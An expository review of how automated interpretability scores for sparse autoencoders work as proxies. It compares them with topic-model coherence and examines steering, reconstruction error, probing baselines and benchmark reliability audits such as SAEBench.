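Topic model researchers went through a similar sequence earlier and tested the outcome on people. A topic model takes a collection of documents and finds topics, each a list of words with probabilities. A topic with "goal", "match", "league" and "striker" near the top is easy to recognise as football. Like an SAE, a topic model is trained without labels for the correct topics.

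Topic models were usually judged by how well they predicted documents they had not seen. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues compared this measure with human judgement. In their word intrusion test, people saw five of a topic's most probable words and one word that did not belong, in random order, and tried to spot the intruder, which is easy if the topic is coherent. Models that predicted unseen documents better sometimes had topics that people found less meaningful.

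Such tests take time, so researchers developed automated coherence scores to stand in for them. A common one, normalised pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together in a reference corpus than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(w_i, w_j)}{p(w_i)\,p(w_j)}}{-\log p(w_i, w_j)}$$

If two words each occur in 1 percent of passages and occur together in 0.5 percent, their score is about 0.74. A topic's score is the average over pairs of its top words. Two words that always appear together score 1, however rare they are, so a topic made of words from one repeated copyright notice could also score 1. The MonoSemanticity Score has the same weakness, since near-copies score higher on it.

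Coherence then became a target. *Coherence-Aware Neural Topic Modeling* (2018), by Ding, Nallapati and Xiang, added a coherence term to the training loss and reported substantially higher coherence with little change in how well the model predicted documents. Newer neural topic models generally scored higher on automated coherence than classical ones, and researchers took this as progress.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues checked that conclusion in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021). They compared a classical model with two neural ones on two document collections, using automated coherence, word intrusion and people's direct ratings of topics. The automated scores ranked one model above the others in cases where the human judgements did not. Researchers had validated the scores on classical models, then relied on them for neural ones without validating them again.

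This fits the weak form of Goodhart's law, but it is not a clean test of optimisation, because the neural models differed from the classical one in many ways besides their coherence scores. Topic models are also easier to check than SAEs because their topics are meant for people to read, so asking people is close to measuring the goal itself. With an SAE, people might agree completely on what a latent's texts have in common and still be wrong about what the network uses the latent for.

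## Does a higher score mean a better explanation of the computation?

An explanation can predict exactly when a latent is active and still be wrong about what the latent does. Auto-interp scores measure only how accurate the prediction is, not how the latent changes later layers or how much of the network's behaviour the whole dictionary accounts for.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When it is active, it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for war in a social or commercial sense, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". The explanation "competition in business and finance" could get a perfect detection score, but a researcher who relied on it would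 wrongly expect amplifying the feature to produce text about companies.

The omission would matter little if high-scoring explanations usually predicted a latent's effects as well. Several teams have tested whether they do.

### Swapping the values of neurons

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They first checked whether the explanations correctly described when the neurons are active, using harder examples than the original test. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each explanation, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron.

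On average, only 64 percent of the phrases that fit an explanation activated the neuron, and the explanation covered only half of the phrases that activated it. For example, one neuron was explained as responding to days of the week, but it was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence and not on "Thursday" in another. Explanations with higher simulation scores were not more accurate on this test (the correlation was −0.1). However, all the sampled scores were between 0.8 and 1, so this correlation is weak evidence about neurons with lower scores.

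Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the model's output in the way their explanations imply. Suppose a neuron represents the year in the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If the researchers replace its activation with the value it has on "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap changes the answer as predicted. They found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. They therefore swapped groups of neurons with similar explanations, for concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations.

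They chose these groups by explanation score, at random, or by how closely each neuron's measured activations matched the concept. Neurons chosen by explanation score did about as well as random ones on most tasks, and modestly better only for numbers. Neurons chosen by measured activations did far better. In the first layer, the 20 percent with the closest match accounted for 80 percent of the effect.

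Huang and colleagues conclude that the explanations have little or no causal force. But in their third group, which relied on measured activations instead of the explanations, knowing when a neuron was active did help to predict its effect. The failure therefore seems to come more from inaccurate explanations than from a mismatch between when neurons are active and what they do. The comparison somewhat favors the measured activations, because the researchers took some of them from the test prompts. The results also may not carry over to SAE latents, because the study tested neurons, which are often polysemantic.

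### Latents that are easier to describe by their effects

Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It is active where such words are likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of text, so its inputs have no simple description. Its detection score was 0.6, so a researcher who kept only high-scoring latents would discard it, although one word describes its effect.

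To find such latents, the team had explanations written from a latent's effects and scored them by intervention. The model generates text with and without a change to the latent, and a second language model judges how probable the explanation $z$ is after reading each text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{changed text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

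The score is positive if the change makes the explanation more probable. Scores are comparable only between interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is trivial to explain. Paulo and colleagues measure strength as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention.

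Latents of a trained SAE scored higher than those of a randomly initialised one, and real explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so latents that are hard to describe by their inputs were, if anything, a little easier to describe by their effects. But each test used its own explanations, so the correlation does not show that accurate input-based explanations predict effects badly.

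Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on the same tests. One of their methods takes a latent's decoder direction $v$ and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activation vector into a score for each token:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

The explainer then reads the tokens with the highest and lowest values in $w$. This needs only one matrix multiplication and no activating texts. The other method amplifies the latent on random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

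The researchers ran two tests on each explanation, using latents and neurons from four models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The explanation passed if the first set produced the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the explained latent and two random ones. A language model then used the explanation to pick out the texts produced by amplifying the explained latent, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

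Explanations written from activating texts usually did better on the input test, and those written from effects did better on the output test, often by large margins. Explanations that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best. The comparison also included descriptions from Choi and colleagues' pipeline, which writes several candidates for each neuron and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These descriptions did best on the input test but worse than explanations written from effects on the output test. Choosing explanations by an input-based score therefore didn't make up for the missing information about effects.

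Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the explanations of 100 latents that had passed both tests. The input-based and output-based explanations were similar for only 41 of them. For 23, the output-based explanation was a more general version of the input-based one. For another 23, the two described different but compatible aspects, such as competition and war. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. In one, the activating texts suggested notable places, organisations or events, while the promoted tokens suggested self-reflection and purpose.

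Output-based explanations also have gaps. They can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express, so they may miss a latent that tracks position in a text. The matrix method works less well in early layers, where a latent may act mostly through later layers. But it can describe latents that input-based methods cannot explain at all. Prompts built from output-based evidence activated 62 percent of the supposedly dead latents sampled from Gemma's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, and 9 percent of those sampled from its MLP layers.

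### Comparing scores across 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026, preprint October 2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues made the largest comparison of auto-interp scores with effects. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five architectures and six sparsity levels, each with about 16,000 latents. They then compared each SAE's average auto-interp score with its average steering score.

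Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation vector while the model writes. A language model rates the result from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept ($C$), stays relevant to the instruction ($I$) and reads fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer that leaves out the concept gets a score of 0, even if it is fluent and relevant. For each of 100 latents per SAE, Wang and colleagues used five instructions to choose one of six steering strengths and another five instructions to compute the score.

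The judge checks the output for the concept given by the explanation from the auto-interp test. The steering score therefore measures whether an explanation written from the latent's inputs also describes its effect on the output, not how strong that effect is. If the explanation for the war feature mentioned only business competition, the feature could score 0 even if it filled the answers with war.

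Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Over all 90 SAEs, $\tau$ was 0.298. This means that, ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher auto-interp score also had the higher steering score in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The table shows the results by sparsity, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The last column repeats the comparison after the researchers selected latents by their effect on the model's next-token probabilities.

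| L0 | SAEs | All sampled latents | Selected latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 15 | 0.54 (0.16 to 0.87) | 0.25 (−0.18 to 0.63) |
| About 80 | 15 | 0.35 (0.00 to 0.63) | 0.29 (−0.07 to 0.59) |
| About 160 | 15 | 0.18 (−0.25 to 0.55) | 0.12 (−0.24 to 0.42) |
| About 320 | 15 | 0.18 (−0.16 to 0.52) | 0.12 (−0.35 to 0.52) |
| About 520 | 15 | −0.22 (−0.59 to 0.16) | −0.18 (−0.65 to 0.35) |
| About 820 | 15 | −0.05 (−0.44 to 0.38) | 0.01 (−0.37 to 0.36) |
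| All | 90 | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.42) | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.22) |

The correlation is highest among the sparsest SAEs, but each row has only 15 SAEs, so the estimates are very uncertain. The data can't rule out a moderate positive correlation even at the highest L0. The correlation averaged 0.17 over the six L0 levels, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. The evidence that auto-interp scores help choose between SAEs of the same sparsity is therefore weak, and some of the overall correlation may come from sparsity itself.

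The correlation also varied by architecture. It was between 0.32 and 0.42 for four of the five, but −0.20 for Gated SAEs, which calculate separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. With only 18 SAEs per architecture, the interval for Gated SAEs is wide, from −0.55 to 0.19.

### Choosing latents by auto-interp score

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report an experiment that bears more directly on Goodhart's law. They kept the 10 percent of latents with the highest auto-interp scores and compared their steering scores with those of all sampled latents. Selecting this way lowered the average steering score by about 35 percent on Gemma-2-2B and 19 percent on Gemma-2-9B, but raised it by 10 percent on Qwen-2.5-3B. On Gemma-2-2B, the score fell for all five architectures. Most of the gain on Qwen came from one architecture.

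Researchers here selected latents for high auto-interp scores and measured steering before and after selection, as a test of the strong form of Goodhart's law requires. On two of the three models, the selected latents steered worse. This is compatible with the positive correlation across SAEs, because a sparser SAE may have better averages on both scores even if the latents with the highest auto-interp scores within each SAE steer worse than the rest.

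One reason may be that high-scoring latents often respond to particular tokens. The paper gives the example of a Gemma-2-2B latent explained as the symbol "pi" in mathematical expressions, which had an auto-interp score of 1.00 and a steering score of 0. When the researchers amplified this latent after "I heard that", the model wrote about people living with their own thoughts. Recognising "pi" may help later layers process a formula without making the model write the symbol.

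The steering score may also be biased towards vague explanations. The paper contrasts the "pi" latent with one that had a steering score of 1.32 and was explained as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts". Amplifying the second latent produced a sentence about a shop planning to open a new branch. Almost any sentence contains a word for an action or process, so a judge could easily find the concept. The latent's auto-interp score was only 0.57, below the 0.71 that a scorer could get on this kind of test by always answering no. A more specific explanation is therefore likely to raise the auto-interp score and make the steering test harder to pass. Some of the drop on the Gemma models could come from differences in how specific the explanations are, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

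### When the correlation disappears

The average steering scores were low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2 on the three models, so few latents can have steered well. Wang and colleagues wondered whether the ineffective latents were hiding a stronger relation. To find effective ones, they amplified each latent after the words "From my experience," and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. If $p_{\max}$ is that probability, the measure is

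$$\Delta C = -\log p_{\max}^{\text{amplified}} + \log p_{\max}^{\text{ordinary}}$$

The value is negative if amplification made the model more confident and positive if it made the model less confident. The researchers formed several small groups from the latents with the most extreme values, ran the steering test on each group, and kept the best-performing group for each SAE.

The average steering score on Gemma-2-2B, for instance, rose from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation between steering scores and auto-interp scores fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, and possibly detrimental, for the most effective latents.

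The method can't support such a strong conclusion, because keeping the group with the best steering score partly selects for luck. Some groups contained as few as one latent in each direction, so luck could matter considerably. It inflates the scores after selection and adds noise to the ranking of SAEs, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The comparison is also uneven, because the steering score now describes a few chosen latents, while the auto-interp score is still an average over 100 random latents from the same SAE. The result shows that an SAE's average auto-interp score is a poor guide to how well its best few latents steer. To find out whether interpretability matters among effective latents, researchers would have to compare the two scores latent by latent, testing the selected latents on new instructions.

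The paper plots the two scores for individual latents before selection. Latents with high auto-interp scores ranged from useless to very effective for steering, and the most effective latents had auto-interp scores across almost the whole range. On Qwen, the very best latents for steering tended to have higher auto-interp scores, which fits the small gain there from selecting by score.

### What the dictionary leaves out

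Even if researchers could explain every latent perfectly, the dictionary might miss much of what the network computes. An auto-interp score doesn't measure this omission, because it covers only the latents in the dictionary. In the experiment with 90 SAEs, dictionaries with higher auto-interp scores tended to leave out more. The scores had a rank correlation of −0.41 with explained variance and −0.43 with a measure of loss recovered.

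Wang and colleagues argue that SAEs steer poorly because training optimises reconstruction and not control. Better reconstruction correlated with lower scores on both auto-interp and steering, so these correlations don't establish whether that explanation is right. Sparsity may explain much of the pattern, because sparser SAEs usually reconstruct less accurately and are easier to describe.

Researchers call the part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct its dark matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that published dark matter figures measure different things. Some give the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, SAEs of three widths each explained at least 65 percent of the variance in a middle layer, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. Other figures, taken from graphs of how latents influence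 one another, give the share of influence that passes through the reconstruction errors. An SAE could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

A small error can also do more damage than its size suggests. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* compares replacing an activation vector with the SAE's copy to replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The SAE's copy changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, in every layer. This may not reflect a fault peculiar to SAEs, since a random error is spread over all directions, including many that hardly affect the predictions, while an SAE that misses a real feature makes an error in a direction the network uses. But in that case the SAE is still losing information that matters to the computation.

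Loss recovered can make such damage look minor because its baseline is a model whose activations have been set to zero, which can barely predict text. Korznikov and colleagues found that their soft-frozen dictionary came close to a trained one on causal editing and matched or sometimes beat fully trained ReLU SAEs at preserving the model's predictions. High loss recovered is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions.

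*What is the functional role of SAE errors* studies what the errors contribute to subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2 2B. Removing the errors from the researchers' account of the task destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a small group of latents from later layers fully repaired it. The researchers suggest that the errors may carry intermediate steps that become recognisable latents only later in the network. If so, the explanations of the later latents could all be accurate while the steps that produce those latents remain unexplained.

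Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that larger SAEs mostly have trouble with the same contexts as smaller ones, and that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, so the errors are far from random noise. According to the survey, the best fit to the error on Gemma 2 9B included a constant that does not shrink as dictionaries grow, and its source is unknown. A larger dictionary usually gets a higher auto-interp score, but this constant part of the error would remain.

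### SAEs against simple probes

If a dictionary captured what a network represents, a classifier using a few of its latents should do about as well as one using the whole activation vector. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by comparing classifiers built on latents with simple probes trained directly on activations, mainly on Gemma-2-9B with the public Gemma Scope SAEs. On their 113 datasets, the latents offered little advantage.

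Some of the apparent advantages of SAEs came from weak baselines. A classifier that could combine SAE latents from every token in a text seemed to do better than probes that couldn't use every token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recounts that this advantage shrank once Kantamneni and colleagues added probes that use attention to combine information from different tokens. The survey argues that more favourable results from other teams don't necessarily conflict with those of Kantamneni's team, because the studies differ in their latents, classifiers, baselines and methods of combining tokens.

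*Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a newer architecture that beats the available baselines on SAEBench's probing tasks but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets, so a developer who looked only at SAEBench would have overestimated the gain.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares SAEs with supervised probes on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Probes trained to recognise the 4,096 most frequent features reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The information was therefore easy to read from the activations, but the SAE did not fully separate it. The comparison favours the probes, though, because each probe is trained on labels for its feature, while an SAE is trained without labels.

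That difference is also the main argument for SAEs. A probe can look only for a concept that someone has already thought of and labelled, whereas an SAE may suggest concepts that nobody had in mind. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes these separate roles in physics. A linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of neutrinos with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that task. For some other physical properties, they did find individual latents they could interpret and test. An SAE can be useful for suggesting concepts even if it doesn't capture everything the model represents.

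### Steering is also a proxy

Auto-interp scores may be useful in the same limited way. An explanation that predicts when a latent is active is a reasonable first hypothesis about that latent. Huang and colleagues, whose results were among the most discouraging, still think the explanations can help people explore ideas about a model's computations. Wang and colleagues expect explanations to remain useful for tasks such as filtering data, and criticize only the use of the scores to select SAEs. For these purposes, a wrong explanation just wastes some time, as long as someone tests it before relying on it.

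A score that correlates weakly with steering may still measure understanding. Steering tests push a latent well beyond its usual activity and check whether a concept appears in the text, but much of what a network computes never appears there. A latent that marks the subject of a sentence might help the model choose between "is" and "are" without making it write about subjects. A correct explanation of that latent could still get a steering score of 0.

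The swapping test is closer to the goal, because it changes a value to one that occurs naturally and checks a specific prediction about the result, but it takes more work, since someone has to design a task for each concept. Steering is easier to automate, so it is more likely to become a target itself. Selecting SAEs by their steering scores would favour latents that act directly on the next word, and explanations so broad that almost any text would satisfy the judge.

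## Would better scores solve the problem?

Researchers have proposed several improvements on the auto-interp score: more repeatable tests, tests that need no written explanation, scores measured against a baseline, and practical tasks. All of these would still be proxies. Each misses certain faults, and a developer could score higher on each without improving the features.

### Do the existing scores repeat?

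In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin audited six of SAEBench's measures. Chanin first scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, the auto-interp score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

Chanin converts this noise into a minimum reliable difference. This is the smallest gap between two SAEs that is unlikely to be luck when a researcher scores each of them once. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the threshold at the 95 percent level is

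$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores contain noise. The value of $t$, about 2.78, allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only five runs. For the auto-interp score the threshold is 0.016, so a researcher who got 0.84 for one SAE and 0.85 for another could not tell which was better. By the same formula, averaging three runs of each SAE would lower the threshold to about 0.009. (The paper's own multiplier for three runs, 1.6, is smaller than the 2.3 that its formula gives.)

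The threshold does not cover changes of corpus, explainer or scorer. It also leaves out luck in training the SAE.

To measure that luck, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in the number of nested levels, from three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would produce: four measures of reconstruction, the causal editing score, and two settings of a probing suite called sae-probes. The auto-interp score did not. On nine measures, including several settings of the task-based tests, a different variant won with each seed, so a developer who trained each variant once would have chosen largely by luck. Avoiding this result does not show that a measure is reliable, because even pure noise would produce three different winners only 37.5 percent of the time. The variants may also be almost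 equally interpretable, in which case even a good measure would not separate them.

Chanin also followed four SAEs of two architectures through training on 1.5 billion tokens. Scores on two task-based measures, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), got worse during training when the tests removed 500 latents. SCR scores also fell at the standard setting of 10 latents for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin advises against using either measure. These results weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, because TPP and SCR are two of the five measures on which they led in SAEBench.

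Sae-probes, which tests how well a few latents can classify texts, was the most reliable measure. It uses the 113 datasets from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared with five in SAEBench's original probing test, and tunes each classifier by cross-validation. With five latents, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.002 across seeds. But it still did not reliably separate variants of the same architecture.

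### Tests on known features

Training might make some latents less clean, so a score that falls during training doesn't prove that the measure is bad. To check, Chanin needed SAEs of known quality and used *SynthSAEBench*. Its main dataset contains 16,384 features with random directions. About two thirds of them form 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. A few features are common and most are rare. Each synthetic activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a random strength, plus a constant offset. A researcher can therefore check directly how closely an SAE's decoder directions match the true ones, and whether each latent is active at the right times.

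Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these data, and built a perfect dictionary from the first 4,096 true features for comparison. The table gives the rank correlation, across the SAEs in the test, between each measure and how well the SAE matches the true directions. The number of latents that the test uses or removes is in brackets.

| Measure | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
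| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (1) | 0.49 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | 0.60 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10) | −0.64 (500) |

Even at its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A developer who kept raising SCR would eventually have to move away from the true features. Sparse probing stops distinguishing SAEs well before they match the true features. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy, although the match to the true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79.

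*SynthSAEBench* describes itself as a lower-bound test. An architecture that fails on data where every feature is a direction by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is much weaker evidence, because real features may not all be directions. The paper also offers the benchmark as a clear target for work on architectures, which encourages developers to fit their designs to its particular feature trees and frequencies. Such details matter, since the correlation between SCR and the true directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often features were active and how much their strength varied. Developers could guard against overfitting by tuning on some versions of the data and testing on others.

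This method can't check the auto-interp score, because the synthetic vectors have no text for a language model to explain. The audit shows that the score's average is highly repeatable, but it doesn't show that a higher average means a closer match to the true features.

### Scoring without a written explanation

The auto-interp score depends on the explainer's skill as well as on the latent. To separate the two, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) leaves out the explanation. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person who has seen examples can tell texts that activate it from texts that don't, even if its meaning doesn't fit in a sentence.

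Their main test, intruder detection, adapts the word intrusion test used to evaluate topic models. The judge sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent, all from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The score is the share of intruders the judge identifies, and random guessing would score 20 percent.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found 65 percent of the intruders, and 78 percent when the passages came from the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, compared with 0.59 to 0.69 for earlier tests. The comparison somewhat favors intruder detection, because the people and the model did exactly the same task. The judge also has to be fairly capable, since a Llama model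 with 8 billion parameters found only 27 percent of the intruders. A version that takes less compute, which checks whether a small embedding model places activating passages close together, correlated with the human scores at only 0.48.

Intruder detection should catch many polysemantic latents. If a latent responds equally often to Socrates and to Los Angeles, the four activating passages will all concern the same subject only one time in eight. Half the time, three will concern one subject and one the other, and the judge must guess which of two odd passages is the intruder. The test could still miss such a latent if one subject always activated it more strongly, because choosing passages from a narrow range of activation strengths would then separate the two subjects.

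A dictionary of token-level latents would probably do very well on this test. The pipeline marks the active tokens in the four activating passages and random tokens in the intruder, so a judge could look only for the passage where the marked word is different. A developer who tuned dictionary size to raise this score would therefore have an incentive to split general latents into narrow ones, as with detection. The test also does not check how a latent affects the network's output.

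### Lift over an uninformative baseline

Scores from different tests are hard to compare because chance differs between them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a framework in which each latent should be an atomic interpretable unit, ideally with one concept per latent and one latent per concept. As evidence that a latent has a coherent meaning, they use the lift of its explanation over an uninformative baseline:

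$$P = \mathbb{E}\left[s(p_e, y)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[s(p_0, y)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the latent's real behaviour on a new text, $p_e$ is the prediction made with the explanation, $p_0$ is the prediction made without any information, and $s$ scores a prediction against $y$. A score of 0.85 on a balanced test, where the baseline is 0.5, is a lift of 0.35. A score of 0.75 on SAEBench's test is a lift of only 0.04, because always answering no scores 0.71.

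Lift prevents researchers from mistaking an easy test for a good dictionary. It does not change how dictionaries rank on the same test, or the incentives that follow, because researchers subtract the same number from every score. Lift also depends on a fair baseline. Where the marks in a passage reveal the answer, as in Neuronpedia's data, a fair baseline is the best rule that ignores the explanation. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that positive lift cannot show that a latent represents only one concept. For example, an explanation that mentions only Socrates would have positive lift for a latent that also responds to Los Angeles.

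Zhang and Wang's test, DAME, gives a judge an explanation and three texts with high, medium and low activation, and asks for the correct order. Guessing succeeds one time in six. DAME also groups latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation. Across more than 600 SAEs, judges ordered the texts correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest. This gap is small on average across SAEs, but scores averaged over all latents can hide it. On two SAEs, the gap was 9.5 and 11.8 points, but Zhang and Wang found no such gap when they scored the same latents with a yes-or-no test.

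On six SAEs, the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points depending on which language models served as explainer and judge, though the dominant latents always did worse on average. A developer could also manipulate which latents count as dominant. In SAEs that do not fix the length of the decoder columns, halving a latent's activations and doubling its decoder column leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the latent's dominance.

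### Fitting one proxy to another

Another way to avoid the cost and randomness of a language-model judge is to compute a score from activations alone. *CE-Bench* does this with 5,000 pairs of stories written by GPT-4.1. Each pair describes the same subject in opposite ways, such as a powerful computer and a useless one. The score is

$$C + I - \alpha S$$

$C$ is the largest difference in any latent between the two stories, $I$ is the largest deviation of any latent from its average over all stories, and $S$ is a sparsity term that apparently grows with the number of active latents. The researchers chose the weight $\alpha$ by trying several values and comparing each resulting ranking of 48 SAEs with SAEBench's interpretability scores.

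| Weight $\alpha$ | Pairs of SAEs in the same order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 77.3% | 0.71 |

*CE-Bench* used the same 48 SAEs for the search and for measuring the reported agreement. Choosing one number leaves little room for overfitting, and the agreement was moderate even without the sparsity term. The more serious problem is that *CE-Bench* treats SAEBench's scores as "ground truth". Sparser SAEs tend to get higher auto-interp scores, perhaps partly for reasons unrelated to understanding, and the sparsity term reproduces that tendency. The researchers also justify taking the largest value instead of the average partly by its closer agreement with SAEBench (0.71 against 0.58).

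A developer could raise this score by lowering L0, regardless of how the features changed. Because $C$ takes the largest value, a single responsive latent can also set it for a whole dictionary, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain one. *CE-Bench* suggests using the score as a lightweight filter during development and reporting several measures at the end. The score may be useful for that, but its agreement with SAEBench isn't independent evidence, because the researchers tuned it to agree.

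### Judging dictionaries by tasks

Many researchers would prefer to judge SAEs by whether they help with a task that matters for its own sake, such as detecting harmful requests or removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Such tasks also allow comparison with methods that don't use SAEs. Chanin cites three such comparisons, in which simple classifiers matched or beat SAEs and prompting steered a model better than SAE latents did. Scores that only compare SAEs with each other could keep rising without anyone noticing that other methods work as well or better.

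Task results can also support auto-interp scores. One SAEBench task tests whether removing latents can make a model forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons while keeping its general abilities. Zhang and Wang found that, among Gemma SAEs, success at this task had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the auto-interp score and −0.56 with loss recovered. Sparsity may explain part of both correlations, but on this task, choosing SAEs by auto-interp score would have worked better than choosing them by loss recovered.

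The objection is that a task with a fixed score becomes a target like any other. SCR began as a practical method for removing bias from a classifier, but as a benchmark it ranked a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones. Researchers designed TPP and causal editing to test whether an SAE separates concepts, but Zhang and Wang found that these scores correlate strongly with loss recovered, at 0.77 and 0.97. A developer could probably raise both scores by reconstructing activations better, without separating concepts more cleanly.

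Probing tasks have an even simpler shortcut. A developer could train a classifier for each of the 113 datasets in sae-probes and use the classifiers as latents. The resulting dictionary would do extremely well on the suite, but researchers couldn't use it to discover new concepts.

Replacing tasks from time to time would make such shortcuts less useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which now favours research guided by practical tasks, recommends regularly checking whether a task has stopped tracking the goal. To notice that, researchers need a measure they have not been optimising.

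### Held-out measures

A held-out measure is one that a developer never uses for tuning and computes only once, on the finished SAE. It works like a test set in machine learning. A developer who tunes width and L0 by auto-interp score could hold out sensitivity or causal editing.

The measure loses its value if the developer looks at it repeatedly. Suppose 20 SAEs are equally good and the noise in each score is 0.004, as it is for the auto-interp average. The best of the 20 would typically score about 0.007 above their mean by luck alone, and differences between training seeds would add more. The same thing can happen across a whole field if researchers publish mainly the designs that do well on a measure, even if nobody tunes for it. The sae-probes suite became part of SAEBench only after the benchmark's publication, so only designers of later SAEs can have tuned for it there.

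A held-out measure must also be able to detect the fault in question. Chanin tested this by damaging a 16,000-latent SAE in two ways. One version had shuffled decoder directions, so each latent wrote another latent's direction. The other had random weights, with a threshold that kept L0 the same. The scores come from a shortened version of the benchmark.

| Measure | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
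|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder left the auto-interp score and both probing scores unchanged, because these tests depend only on when latents are active. The most reliable measure in the audit therefore misses this fault, as the auto-interp score does. TPP and SCR detect it but are too erratic to rank ordinary SAEs. The synthetic results had suggested that probing scores track decoder quality. That correlation holds among ordinary SAEs, whose encoders and decoders train together, but fails when someone changes only one of them.

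### Several measures together

Using several measures helps when one catches faults that another misses. If two measures each miss a certain fault in 20 percent of the dictionaries that have it, and their misses are independent, both miss it in 4 percent. If neither can detect the fault, every dictionary with that fault passes both, and adding a third measure of the same kind does not help.

Auto-interp and reconstruction scores complement each other fairly well, because a developer who has to keep both high can't use the easiest ways of raising either. An SAE with a shuffled decoder would reconstruct activations very badly, and so would a dictionary with one latent for each token in the vocabulary, despite its nearly perfect auto-interp score. The two scores also tend to conflict, with a rank correlation of −0.66 between auto-interp score and loss recovered across the SAEBench dictionaries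 that Zhang and Wang analysed.

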